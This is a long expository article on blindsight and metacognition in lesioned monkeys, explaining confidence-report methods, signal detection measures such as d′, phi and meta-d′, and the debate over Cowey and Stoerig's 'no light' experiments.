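# When monkeys answer correctly but report not knowing: lesion and inactivation studies, and the comparison with language models

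## How a monkey reports confidence, and how a report can come apart from performance

A macaque monkey with damage to its primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, watches a touch screen. A light flashes briefly in the affected part of its visual field. When every trial has a light and the monkey must touch where it flashed, the monkey is right more than nine times in ten. But when some trials have no light and the monkey can touch a white square to signal "no light", it touches the square after the same kind of flash.

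Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published this result in 1995 and took it as evidence that monkeys can have blindsight, which is the ability, after damage to V1, to respond at above-chance levels to visual stimuli that the subject reports not seeing. Human patients had already denied seeing lights that they could locate. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Cowey recalls that researchers still lacked a matching denial from a monkey, and that they got one from the task with the white square. Researchers have since produced related results by inactivating other brain areas for a few hours, in tests of memory as well as vision. Since 2025 they have also studied language models that answer a question correctly in one format and say they don't know the answer in another.

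Such results are dissociations, in which damage or an intervention changes one measure but not another. Here, some kind of report changes while performance, meaning how often the subject answers the main question (where, which, seen before or not) correctly, stays the same. Monkeys can report in several ways, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating them all as measures of the same thing.

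### Reward in place of instructions

A human volunteer can be told to "say yes if you saw it", but a monkey learns what a response means only from what follows it. *Protocol for making an animal model of "blindsight" in macaque monkeys* (Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical arrangement, in which the laboratory limits the monkey's water outside the experiment and each correct trial delivers about 0.2 millilitres through a tube. The monkey drinks 100 to 300 millilitres in a day's session, which works out at 500 to 1,500 rewarded answers.

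Monkeys can't give a spoken reply, so experimenters also have to use reward to get a report. They set the rewards so that one response offers the best expected reward when the monkey is probably right and another when it is probably wrong, then treat the monkey's choice as a report. But Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, point out that a person's "yes" or "no" is an introspective report of awareness, whereas a monkey's is an economic decision about juice. A monkey that grows less thirsty, or less patient with delays, may change its responses even when what it sees or remembers stays the same.

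In this work, a "confidence report" is a second response that earns the most reward when it matches the chance that the answer is correct. The term leaves open what the animal feels, if anything.

### Four response formats

In a forced-choice task, a target is always present and the subject must pick one of the offered answers. Yoshida and Isa, for example, showed a target at one of two positions and rewarded the monkey for moving its eyes to it. Because the monkey cannot answer "nothing there", caution cannot lower its score, but guessing can raise it. A blind guess between two positions is right half the time, so Yoshida and Isa calculate that 90% correct corresponds to identifying the target on 80% of trials and guessing correctly on half of the other 20%.

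A yes-no task includes trials with no target, and the subject must indicate whether a target is present. Four outcomes are possible: a hit ("yes" to a target), a miss ("no" to a target), a false alarm ("yes" with no target) and a correct rejection ("no" with no target). Laboratories differ in what counts as "no". *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes Cowey and Stoerig's experiment, in which the monkey said "no" by touching a white square that stayed on the screen in the healthy half of its visual field. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys said "no" by keeping their eyes still for more than 700 milliseconds. The format can also test memory. The monkey sees a list of pictures and later picks either a test picture, if it was on the list, or a symbol for "not seen". In all these tasks the monkey reports on the light or the picture and makes no separate judgement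 of its own accuracy.

The opt-out task adds such a judgement by letting the subject skip the test for a small certain reward. In an experiment by the psychologist Robert Hampton, which *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises, macaques saw a picture and had to pick it out after a delay, and on some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. They declined more often after long delays, when their memory was worse. An animal that declines for good reasons should also do better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it cannot decline. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports this pattern in monkeys judging the order in which pictures had appeared.

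A monkey could produce this pattern without monitoring anything internal if it had learned that long delays or faint stimuli tend to lead to errors. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen, 2014) describes a design that rules out this simple form of cue learning. Monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots moved left or right. On a random half of trials, a "sure bet" target appeared well after the dots had gone. The monkeys were more accurate when they turned down the sure bet than when it wasn't offered, even among trials with identical dots. Their choice to accept or decline it therefore depended on something inside the animal that varied from trial to trial. Another explanation remains possible. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, note that when opting out competes directly with answering, a monkey may opt out merely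 because no answer attracts it strongly.

Opting out also means that the monkey gives no answer on the trials it declines. The experimenter can't know whether it would have been right on any one of those trials, and has to estimate its accuracy from trials without the option.

In post-decision wagering, the subject answers first and then places a high or low bet on that answer. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine that included one of the first six. After touching a picture, the monkey chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors. Some laboratories add a penalty. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*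 describes an experiment by Paul Middlebrooks and Marc Sommer in which a monkey that bet high on a wrong answer got no reward and a five-second time-out.

These payoffs determine when a high bet is worth making. Without a time-out, a monkey that maximised its reward would bet high whenever its chance of being right exceeded the small reward divided by the large one. If the small reward is 60% of the large one, the monkey would bet high when it was more than 60% likely to be right. In a task with two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so a low bet makes sense only if the small reward is more than half the large one or a wrong high bet carries a penalty. The share of high bets therefore depends on the payoffs, how the animal weighs risk, and how accurate its answers are.

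### Signal detection theory

The calculation that turned 90% correct into 80% identified treats every trial as either seen or unseen. Signal detection theory instead assumes that each trial produces a single number, the evidence, which tends to be higher when a light is present but varies from trial to trial even when the screen stays the same. The observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds the level it requires, called the criterion.

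Suppose the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 2 on light trials, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2. With the criterion at 1, the observer says "yes" to 84% of lights and 16% of blanks. If the observer becomes stricter and moves the criterion to 2, it says "yes" to only 50% of lights and about 2% of blanks, but its sensitivity is still 2.

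A dimmer light can produce the same miss rate. If the evidence on light trials averages 1 and the criterion returns to 1, the observer again reports 50% of lights, but its false-alarm rate stays at 16% and d′ falls to 1. Distinguishing caution from poor vision therefore requires the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. Researchers calculate d′ by converting both rates into standard-deviation units with the normal curve and subtracting the false-alarm value from the hit value.

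A two-position forced choice doesn't depend on a criterion for saying "yes". The observer picks the position with the stronger evidence, and with a d′ of 2 it is right about 92% of the time. An animal with that sensitivity and a strict criterion would therefore locate 92% of lights in the forced choice but deny half of them in a yes/no task, even though its vision is the same in both. A contrast between forced-choice accuracy and "yes" responses, like the one in the opening case, proves little until someone has measured the false alarms.

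Real data often violate the simplifying assumption of equal spreads. When light trials and blank trials have different spreads, researchers use Da, which divides the distance between the averages by a combined spread (the square root of the mean of the two variances). To estimate Da, they need to measure the observer's responses at several criteria. Yoshida and Isa did this by varying the proportion of trials with a target from block to block, and the monkeys responded more readily when targets were more common. Plotting hits against false alarms across such blocks gives a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC, whose shape shows both sensitivity and whether the spreads are equal.

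The same theory can account for confidence. Suppose that, for the monkeys judging moving dots, positive evidence favours "right", negative evidence favours "left", and the criterion is 0. Evidence of 2.0 and evidence of 0.1 both lead to the answer "right", but the first answer is much more likely to be correct. Fetsch and colleagues explain that distance from the criterion is therefore a reasonable stand-in for confidence, and an observer can bet high whenever that distance exceeds a second threshold. They also stress that the theory leaves out time. When an animal decides how long to look, slow decisions tend to go with weak evidence and low confidence, and time seems to affect confidence in its own right. A monkey might therefore place its bets by noticing how slowly it had answered.

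### Three results that look alike

After brain damage, a monkey may report "yes, present" less often because it has become less sensitive to the stimulus, has adopted a stricter criterion for answering yes, or both. These answers are about the stimulus, and they don't show whether the monkey could judge its own accuracy, because it had no way to report that judgment.

A lower confidence level reflects a change in the second threshold. The monkey declines more tests or places fewer high bets, whether it is right or wrong, because it has become more cautious or now finds the small reward more attractive. Its bets may still distinguish its correct answers from its errors as well as before.

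Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence reports separate a subject's correct answers from its errors. A monkey that loses it may bet high as often as before, but no longer mainly on the trials it answers correctly. In signal detection terms, extra noise has entered the evidence after it was used for the answer but before it was used for the bet. Of the three results, only this one fits an animal that remains accurate but can no longer tell when it is right, though any of them could be summarized as "the monkey knew but reported not knowing".

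Post-decision wagering can separate the last two, because it yields a two-by-two table: answer right or wrong, bet high or low. The phi coefficient condenses that table into one number, the correlation between being right and betting high:

φ = (correct-high × wrong-low − correct-low × wrong-high) ÷ √(total correct × total wrong × total high × total low)

It is 1 when every correct answer gets a high bet and every error a low one, and 0 when the bets are unrelated to accuracy. The table below shows three invented sessions of 60 trials each.

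| | Before | Bets lose their link to accuracy | Fewer high bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high bet | 28 | 24 | 19 |
| Correct, low bet | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| Wrong, high bet | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong, low bet | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| High bets | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| Phi | 0.31 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the "before" session, the monkey bets high on 28 of its 45 correct answers (62%) and 4 of its 15 errors (27%). The phi correlation between betting high and answering correctly is (28 × 11 − 17 × 4) / √(45 × 15 × 32 × 28), or 240 divided by about 778, which is 0.31.

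In the next column, accuracy and the number of high bets are unchanged, but the monkey now bets high on 53% of its correct answers and 53% of its errors. The cross-products are both 168, so phi is 0. The monkey has lost only its metacognitive sensitivity, and an experimenter who looked only at the two totals would miss the change.

In the last column, accuracy stays at 45 while high bets fall from 32 to 20, and phi barely changes. The monkey has become less willing to bet high, but the high bets it does place are, if anything, slightly more likely to be on correct answers.

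### What phi and meta-d′ leave mixed

However, phi can reach 1 only if the number of high bets equals the number of correct answers. If the monkey with 45 correct answers bets high on just six trials and is right on all six, phi is only 0.19, even though no other placement of six high bets could give a higher phi. A large enough drop in confidence level can therefore be mistaken for a loss of metacognitive sensitivity.

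Phi also varies with accuracy. On an easy task, the evidence behind correct answers usually lies far from the criterion, while the few errors occur when noise pushes the evidence just across it, so distance from the criterion clearly separates correct answers from errors. On a hard task, most of the evidence lies near the criterion whether the answer is right or wrong, so the same animal using the same rule for its bets will have a lower phi.

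The alternative measure, meta-d′, is estimated from the bets. It is the sensitivity that an ideal subject, whose bets used all the evidence behind its answers, would need for its bets to separate correct answers from errors as well as the real subject's bets do. Because meta-d′ has the same units as d′, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the bets use as much of the evidence as the answers do, and a ratio below 1 suggests that some of the evidence was lost before the bet. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when more evidence arrives after a hurried answer.

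Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures on large sets of human data. In one test, Rahnev corrupted a few per cent of trials by lowering the confidence rating by a point where the answer was right and raising it by a point where it was wrong. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In one data set, corrupting 2% of trials lowered meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and corrupting 6% lowered it to 0.72.

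The same assessment found that neither phi nor plain meta-d′ isolates metacognitive sensitivity. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, phi rose by an average of 1.34 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47, both very large effects. Recoding the ratings towards higher confidence raised phi by 0.81 and meta-d′ by 0.44. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ changed much less, by −0.18 with difficulty and 0.27 with confidence level, but it becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing overcorrects, and Rahnev advises against using it to correct for differences in performance.

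In the monkey experiments, a fall in phi is good evidence of lost metacognitive sensitivity if accuracy and the number of high bets are unchanged, but weaker evidence if either has changed. The number of trials also matters, because estimates from odd and even trials correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials but at only 0.42 with 50. Rahnev therefore recommends at least 100 trials per subject. Sixty trials, though enough to show the arithmetic, are too few to support a claim about a real animal.

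### Lesions, inactivation and double dissociation

A permanent lesion destroys a large amount of tissue, and researchers can test the animal for months afterward, but the animal changes during that time. Takakuwa and colleagues train the monkey on an eye-movement task for about four weeks, remove V1 surgically, and then train it again. In Yoshida and Isa's two monkeys, accuracy at looking to the correct one of two positions fell almost to chance just after surgery and took about eight weeks to settle above 90%. Their main comparison of tasks came more than a year later. By then, the results reflected both the missing cortex and whatever the rest of the brain had learned to do without it. If the damage is limited to one side of the brain, researchers can use the unaffected half of the visual field as a comparison within the same animal.

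Reversible inactivation avoids the long wait. The experimenter injects a small amount of muscimol, a drug that activates inhibitory receptors and so silences the neurons around the needle for some hours. The monkey does the task before and after the injection, and on another day it serves as its own control. Cowey credits reversible methods, brain imaging and recording from awake animals with reducing the number of monkeys researchers need and increasing what they learn from each.

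An injection does more than silence neurons. The needle and the fluid press on tissue, and by the second half of a session the monkey is more tired and less thirsty. As a control, researchers repeat the procedure at the same site with saline. If the monkey's bets go wrong after muscimol but not after saline, the needle and the passage of time are poor explanations. Ultrasound is a newer method that needs no needle. Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, used it to disrupt prefrontal areas in macaques that chose, before each test, which of two tasks to attempt.

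If silencing a brain area disrupts a monkey's bets but not its answers, the result is a single dissociation. It is hard to rule out that betting is simply the more fragile skill. Mild drowsiness or a slight loss of motivation could disrupt the bets before it affected performance on a well-practised memory test. Finding no change in the answers is also weak evidence that they were unaffected if there were few sessions or the answers were already close to perfect.

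A double dissociation answers the fragility objection. If silencing one area harms only the first measure and silencing another harms only the second, neither measure can be more fragile in general. *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, 2017) reported this pattern for two prefrontal sites, but the two measures were bets on older memories and bets on more recent ones, and recognition itself stayed intact in both cases. To separate betting from answering in the same way, researchers would also need to find an area whose silencing harms the answers but leaves the bets as well informed as the remaining evidence allows. This is difficult to demonstrate because phi and meta-d′ both fall when accuracy falls, even in an animal whose self-monitoring is untouched.

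## 1967 to 2012: monkeys that locate a light and then report no light

The oldest of these experiments concern vision and grew out of work on Helen, a rhesus monkey. Lawrence Weiskrantz, then a psychologist at Cambridge, had surgically removed V1 from both sides of her brain, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's doctoral student, recalls finding this odd, because the operation had left intact a second, much older pathway from the eye to the midbrain, which frogs use to see. So Humphrey sat with Helen and offered her treats for any attempt to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching out to touch a small flashing light. Humphrey and Weiskrantz began publishing on her vision in 1967. Seven years after the first sessions,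 she could run around a complicated arena, avoid the obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

Helen's sight had not returned to normal. According to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*, she could find her way about but couldn't recognise faces or food. Humphrey suspected that she doubted she could see at all, because she stumbled about as if in the dark when something upset or frightened her. This is weak evidence, since fear impairs many skills and nobody had given Helen a way to report what she saw.

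Other monkeys without V1 recovered in a similar way. The historical review *Roots of blindsight* describes areas of lost vision that were never completely blind and that shrank over months of testing, but only with sustained practice. In the 1990s, Tirin Moore and colleagues found that monkeys that lost V1 on one side at two months old had more remaining vision as adults than monkeys that lost it in adulthood.

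### Patients who guess correctly

People with the same damage said they were blind. Cowey recalls the usual explanation that, in human evolution, the cortex had taken over work that older parts of the brain still do in monkeys. But researchers had tested the two species differently, asking patients whether they saw anything and making monkeys choose.

In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost gave patients a test closer to the monkeys'. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits them with first demonstrating that patients who insist they see nothing in part of the visual field can still locate a stimulus there when asked to guess. Weiskrantz and colleagues then studied a patient known as D.B., who had become blind in one half of his visual field after surgeons removed a growth affecting the visual cortex on the opposite side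 of his brain. They first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that the match became very clear when he pointed with a finger instead, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance. D.B., who had protested against being made to guess, was very surprised by his results.

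Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight. In *Blindsight revisited*, Weiskrantz (1996) reports that only a minority of patients with V1 damage have shown it when tested. Critics suggested that patients were detecting light that scattered from the blind part of the field into the healthy part. To check this, experimenters aimed the light at the optic disc, the natural blind spot where nerve fibres leave the eye. Patients couldn't detect it there but reliably detected it in the blind field just around the disc, so they were not relying on scattered light.

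The most informative human experiments collect the guess and the denial on the same trial. G.Y., who lost his left V1 after a road accident at age eight, watched a spot move in his blind field. Two keys were for the direction of movement, which he had to guess if necessary, and two were for whether he had any experience of the event, however slight. As the experimenters lowered the contrast, he reported an experience on far fewer trials, but his answers about direction stayed highly accurate even when he reported none. With fast movement, however, G.Y. said he "knew" that something had moved, and which way, although he did not see it.

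Monkeys had so far done only the guessing half of such an experiment. A monkey would touch a light in its affected field in the same way whether it saw a dim light or, like D.B., located the light without seeing it.

### A square for "no light"

In 1995, Cowey and Stoerig set out to supply the missing half with monkeys that had lost V1 on only one side of the brain. Each side of the brain receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, so these monkeys were hemianopic, with one half of the field affected and the other normal.

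The localisation task came first, with a light on every trial. According to Allen-Hermanson, the monkey started each trial by touching a square in the middle of the screen, and the light then flashed in one of the four corners. Random guessing would therefore have been right a quarter of the time, but the monkeys were right more than 90% of the time in the affected half.

The second task added blank trials and the large white square, which the monkeys could touch to report "no light". According to Weiskrantz, they first learned to distinguish "light" from "no light" with lights only in the healthy half of the visual field. The experimenters added occasional probe lights on the affected side only after this training. A normal monkey touches such a light, but these monkeys consistently touched the white square. Yoshida and Isa describe correct responses to lights in the affected half as "virtually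 absent".

A gap this large is hard to explain by a few lapses. How to interpret it is less certain, because the monkeys never gave both answers to the same flash, as G.Y. did with his four keys. Cowey and Stoerig inferred the combination by comparing the two tasks.

Two years later, Cowey and Stoerig published a fuller set of tests in *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997). They first measured how bright a light had to be for each of three monkeys to locate it. Sensitivity in the affected half was lower by 0.3 to 1.5 log units, so a light there had to be between 2 and about 30 times as bright as one in the healthy half. When the lights were comfortably above that threshold, the monkeys located them almost perfectly. This counters one simple explanation of the 1995 result, that the lights were too dim.

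In a new test, the monkeys learned to make one response to a single light and another to a pair, and the experimenters varied the relative positions of the paired lights. Whenever one light of a pair lay in the affected half, two of the three monkeys responded as if only the light in the healthy half had appeared. No trial was blank, so the monkeys were not falling back on a "nothing there" response. But each critical trial had a competing light on the healthy side. People with parietal lobe damage often miss one of two simultaneous lights although they can see either alone, which doctors attribute to attention, and a similar problem might explain the monkeys' responses. The result was also less uniform than in the blank-trial test, which showed one light or none. All three monkeys treated lights in the affected half as blanks in that test, but the third monkey did not consistently ignore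 the second light in this one.

### The same test for people, and a slower touch

Touching a white square is not the same as saying "I saw nothing", so it helps to give the task to people, who can also say what they saw. Stoerig, Aspasia Zontanou and Cowey compared four men with cortical blindness and a monkey in *Aware or unaware* (2002), and Yoshida and Isa report that human blindsight subjects who took the identical task after 1995 showed a dissociation similar to the monkeys'. People, then, can touch the square and also say they saw nothing. Extending this to monkeys is still an argument from analogy, but a better one than before, because the two species now match on the guess and the "no light" response, and only the spoken report is missing.

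The ignored light still affects the monkeys' behaviour. Cowey mentions a 1998 experiment in which a light in the affected half of the visual field, shown a few hundred milliseconds before a target in the healthy half, markedly slowed the monkeys' response to the target. The same happened in patients.

Cowey and Iona Alexander looked for such a trace in the "no light" response itself. In *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (2012), they retested the three hemianopic monkeys and added a fourth, which had normal vision at the start of the study and became hemianopic later. The targets were now striped patches of very high contrast (0.95 on a scale that ends at 1), which earlier tests had shown were easy to detect and locate in the blind half. With rare exceptions, the monkeys still classified the patches as blanks, even when the patches moved. But they were slower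 to touch the square after a real target than after a true blank. Both responses required the same movement to the same place on the screen, so the extra time must have come from the target.

A human hemianope did a matching test and said after each reach whether he had been "aware" or "unaware" of the target. He was fastest when he was aware and correct. When he said he was unaware and just guessing, he was right more often than chance, and he was faster on right guesses than on wrong ones.

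Cowey and Alexander conclude that the monkeys, like the man, know that something has happened in the blind half but do not perceive it as a light. The delay supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is still the monkeys' choice of the square, which Cowey and Alexander interpret based on what the man told them. A slow "no" could also have other causes, such as sensory evidence that falls just short of a strict criterion.

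If a monkey can tell a target from a blank well enough for its reaction time to differ, its choice of the white square shows how it classified the event given the available responses, not that it had no information about the target. G.Y. made a similar distinction when he said that he knew about a fast movement without seeing it. The monkeys couldn't give that kind of answer because their only options were "touch the light" and "no light".

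### Memory load and attention

In *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys* (2006), the philosophers Sean Kelly and Christopher Mole accept the results of the 1995 experiment but deny that they amount to blindsight. They argue that the blindsight interpretation has a hidden assumption that a light the monkey does not consciously see in the second task could not have been consciously seen in the first. If the two tasks differ in what they allow the animal to notice, the monkey may have consciously seen the light it located, in the ordinary way, and simply failed to notice the light it called a blank.

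They see such a difference in the rules. In the localisation task the monkey only has to remember to touch whatever flashes, while in the other it must also remember to touch the white square if nothing flashes. Allen-Hermanson sets out their reasoning from this difference to a missed light. The longer rule takes up more working memory, the small store of information a subject holds in mind while acting. A task that takes up more working memory also holds attention more tightly, and whatever lies outside the focus of attention gets less processing. People often fail to see what they are not attending to. In a well-known experiment, viewers absorbed in a ball game did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

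The first part of this chain is the weaker one. Kelly and Mole cite, among other human evidence, a test in which people read names while ignoring pictures of faces. Holding a hard series of numbers in mind made them *more* distractible by the faces, because the numbers used up memory that the reading needed. Kelly and Mole have to suppose that a longer rule has the opposite effect and narrows attention, because it is part of the task. That is possible, but nobody had measured how much memory the extra clause takes up in a monkey that has practised it for weeks.

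The gorilla comparison is also inexact, because those viewers were not looking for a gorilla, whereas the monkeys were watching for flashes and were rewarded for finding them. Kelly and Mole anticipate this objection and reply that nobody knows whether a brain-damaged animal, with its attention fixed elsewhere, might miss even a stimulus that matters to its task.

Several other differences between the two tasks could each have altered how the monkeys divided their attention, without involving working memory. In the earliest experiments most flashes came on the healthy side, which would have taught the monkeys to attend there, although Kelly and Mole grant that later versions corrected this. Yoshida and Isa add that the white square, which was large and conspicuous, was on the screen only in the second task. In their earlier work, monkeys with a V1 lesion that watched film clips freely almost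 always looked first at something conspicuous in the healthy half of the visual field. The number of possible target positions also differed, and several months passed between the two tests.

### Allen-Hermanson's reply

Allen-Hermanson concedes that the 1995 design is flawed and that its results do not by themselves establish blindsight. He still thinks blindsight is the better explanation, because disorders of attention look different.

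He compares the monkeys with patients who have dorsal simultanagnosia, a condition that follows damage to the parietal lobe. These patients can recognise a single object, even a complicated one such as a face, but their attention stays fixed on it, so they may see a camel's rider but not the camel. They also can't point to where the object is. Monkeys without V1 have roughly the opposite profile. They can locate a flash but can't recognise a piece of fruit or a model snake in the affected half of the visual field, even when they seem to be attending to that side, and a snake should capture a monkey's attention. The parietal areas that direct spatial attention in both humans and monkeys also lie outside V1, so removing V1 is unlikely to cause a disorder of attention.

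This is a good answer to the objection that the operation damaged the monkeys' attention, but attention could still explain the results without any such damage. The 1997 thresholds show that the lesion weakened the signal from one side. If the second task was harder and drew attention to the healthy side, the monkeys might have missed the weak signal but not the strong one. Normal monkeys would then pass the task and lesioned ones would fail it, even though attention was intact in both. There is some evidence that attention matters in the affected half of the visual field. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* reports that lesioned monkeys look to a target there more successfully when a cue gives some information about where it will be. This explanation accounts less well for how consistently the monkeys failed. With a weak signal and wandering attention,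 they should still have reported a fair number of lights, but in the square task they reported hardly any, even at a contrast of 0.95.

Allen-Hermanson also suggests obtaining both answers with one touch instead of comparing two tasks. A monkey with an intact brain would first learn to touch a green square if anything had flashed on either side and a red square if nothing had. The flashes would then become Xs and Os, and the monkey would learn to touch one part of the green square for an X and another for an O. After that, the experimenters would remove V1 on one side and show an X in the affected half of its visual field.

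If the monkey had failed to notice the X, it should touch the red square anywhere, since it would have no information about the shape. If it had blindsight, it should touch red, for "nothing there", and should tend to touch the part of red that corresponds to an X. The monkey would then deny that there was a shape and identify it correctly in a single movement, much as G.Y. did with the keys in a single trial. The plan's weakness, as Allen-Hermanson admits, is that the monkey could never have practised choosing a part of the red square, because in training red always meant that there was no shape to report. A random touch on red would therefore not count against blindsight, since the habit might have failed to carry over, but a correct touch would be hard to explain without blindsight.

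*Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, a 2026 mouse study, uses a simpler way to keep memory load constant: it mixes the two kinds of trial. On some trials a target appears on one side together with a central target that serves as an opt-out, on others the side target appears alone, and on others the screen is blank. The mice learn the task before they lose V1 on one side. A mouse with blindsight should run to the centre when the opt-out is present, as if the side target were missing, and run to the side target when it appears alone. It should also run to that side less often when the screen is blank, which separates blindsight from blind guessing. The paper reports blindsight-like behaviour. Memory load cannot explain the difference between trials with and without the opt-out, because the mouse has to remember the same rules throughout. The central target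 might still draw attention away from the side target, as the white square might have done.

### Why not touch the light?

Allen-Hermanson, who defends the blindsight reading, asks why the monkey in the 1995 study gave up a reward it could earn, which is strange on any account of the result. In the second task, the monkey would still have earned a reward for touching the place where the light had flashed. It had shown that it could do this more than nine times in ten, and if it has blindsight, it did not need to see the light consciously to succeed.

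Allen-Hermanson argues that the monkeys were not confusing the two tasks, because a confused monkey would touch the light some of the time. They also did not touch the light first and then the square, as an animal might if it were guided to a target but saw nothing when it got there. He conjectures that the conscious judgement "nothing there" suppresses the unconscious command to reach. On his account, an arm can make only one movement at a time, and the conscious system controls it when the two systems disagree. He connects this with the human patients, who seldom use their blindsight unprompted and have to be coaxed into guessing.

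The slow touches that Cowey and Alexander measured two years later fit this idea, since resolving a conflict between two commands should take time. Helen's behavior may fit it too. She had lost V1 on both sides, so she had no healthy half of the visual field to produce a conflicting command, and she used her remaining sight quite freely. But she was only one animal and had been patiently encouraged for years, and no experiment described here tested the conjecture directly.

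The monkeys may simply have been following a rule they learned in training. They learned the "no light" response with lights in the healthy half only, so they could have earned every reward by touching any light in that half and otherwise touching the square. A monkey that kept following this rule would touch the square for every light in the affected half, whether or not it saw the light. Allen-Hermanson notices this problem in his own design and therefore wants the monkeys to learn the colours before surgery, but the problem applies equally to the experiment he is defending. If the monkeys did follow this rule, that would solve his puzzle but also undermine much of the evidence for blindsight.

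Later versions of the task make this less likely. Once flashes came about equally often on both sides, following the simple rule would have lost the monkey a reward on a large share of trials, so an animal that could see the lights had good reason to abandon it. Cowey and Alexander's fourth monkey provides more direct evidence against this explanation, because it started out with normal vision on both sides.

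A monkey may also have detected something on the affected side but judged it too faint to touch when the square was the safer choice. This objection about the monkey's criterion for reporting a light led Yoshida and Isa to repeat the comparison in 2015 with identical lights in both tasks.

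## 1997 to the 2020s: is it lost sensitivity or only cautious reporting?

The objection about criteria is older than the monkey experiments. In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith argued that patients with blindsight see weakly in the affected part of the visual field, and that they apply a stricter criterion when asked whether they saw a light than when forced to choose between alternatives. Phillips and Block, philosophers who have debated unconscious perception, note that this "problem of the criterion" had already cast doubt on much early work with healthy volunteers.

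The cautious observer described earlier, with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 2, shows how this could happen. It is right on about 92% of two-choice trials, yet says "yes" to only half the targets and about 2% of blanks.

Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys missed nearly every light, but cautious reporting could produce even that large a gap between the tasks. If the same observer raises its criterion to 4, it reports about 2% of the lights and says "yes" to only three blanks in 100,000. An experimenter would probably never see a false alarm, and couldn't reliably calculate d′ with hit and false-alarm rates both so close to zero.

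### Healthy rats that miss lights they can locate

Animals with undamaged brains can behave this way. Osako, Sakurai and Hirokawa (2018), in *Subjective decision threshold for accurate visual detection performance in rats*, trained three rats to hold their noses in a central port. A light then came on for a fifth of a second on the left or right, or didn't come on at all. The rats earned water by going to the lit side or, on blank trials, by staying in the centre. On a random half of trials, a shutter closed the central port half a second after the light was due, so the rat had to pick a side.

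When the centre stayed open, the rats chose the correct side on more than 90% of the trials in which they went to a side, however dim the light. But they stayed put, as if there had been no light, on about 20% of trials with the brightest light and about 80% with the dimmest. They went to a side on only 3.7% of trials with no light.

The shutter trials are more interesting because a rat can give both a "no" and a location for the same flash. With the centre open, more than 95% of correct choices came within the first half second, so a rat still in the centre when the shutter closed had usually decided on "no light". When the rats were then forced to choose a side, all three picked the correct one more often than chance at the two brighter levels, and one did so even at the dimmest.

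Osako and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to a conservative criterion. They doubt that the rats were choosing a safe reward in the centre when unsure about a light, since staying there was never rewarded if a light had come on. But a rat can't be certain whether a light has come on, and the researchers concede that changing the size of the centre reward would be a better test. They also trained the rats to keep false alarms rare and did not measure sensitivity at several criteria.

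The rats had an intact V1, so an animal can locate a light after in effect reporting that there was none, even without V1 damage. To show that the damage has a further effect, an experimenter has to measure sensitivity in both tasks and find a difference that no choice of criterion could produce.

### G.Y.'s sensitivity and his criterion

In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Cowey made this measurement in G.Y., the patient who had used four keys to report the direction of movement and his own awareness. They gave him a yes-no task and a forced-choice task with the same stimulus. In the forced-choice task, the target appeared in one of two time intervals, and he had to say which.

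Comparing d′ across the two tasks requires a correction, because the observer has one sample of evidence in a yes-no trial but can compare two in a two-alternative forced-choice trial. Under signal detection theory, d′ calculated from forced-choice answers should therefore be √2 (about 1.41) times d′ from yes-no answers. An accuracy of 92% on the forced-choice task gives a raw d′ of about 2.8, which becomes about 2 after dividing by √2.

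In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, the philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau stress that Azzopardi and Cowey estimated yes-no sensitivity from a full ROC curve, so their result did not depend on the signals for targets and blanks having equal spreads. The √2 rule held for normal observers and in the healthy half of G.Y.'s visual field. With a static target in his blind half, his forced-choice sensitivity was higher than the rule predicts.

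A year later Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), tested G.Y. with static and moving targets and found that his criterion differed between the forced-choice and yes-no tasks. Phillips gives the size of the difference in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the most detailed recent defence of the criterion objection. G.Y.'s criterion was close to neutral in the forced-choice task but about two standard deviations stricter than neutral in the yes-no task. At a d′ of 2, an observer with that yes-no criterion would report only 16% of targets, with one false alarm in roughly 740 blanks.

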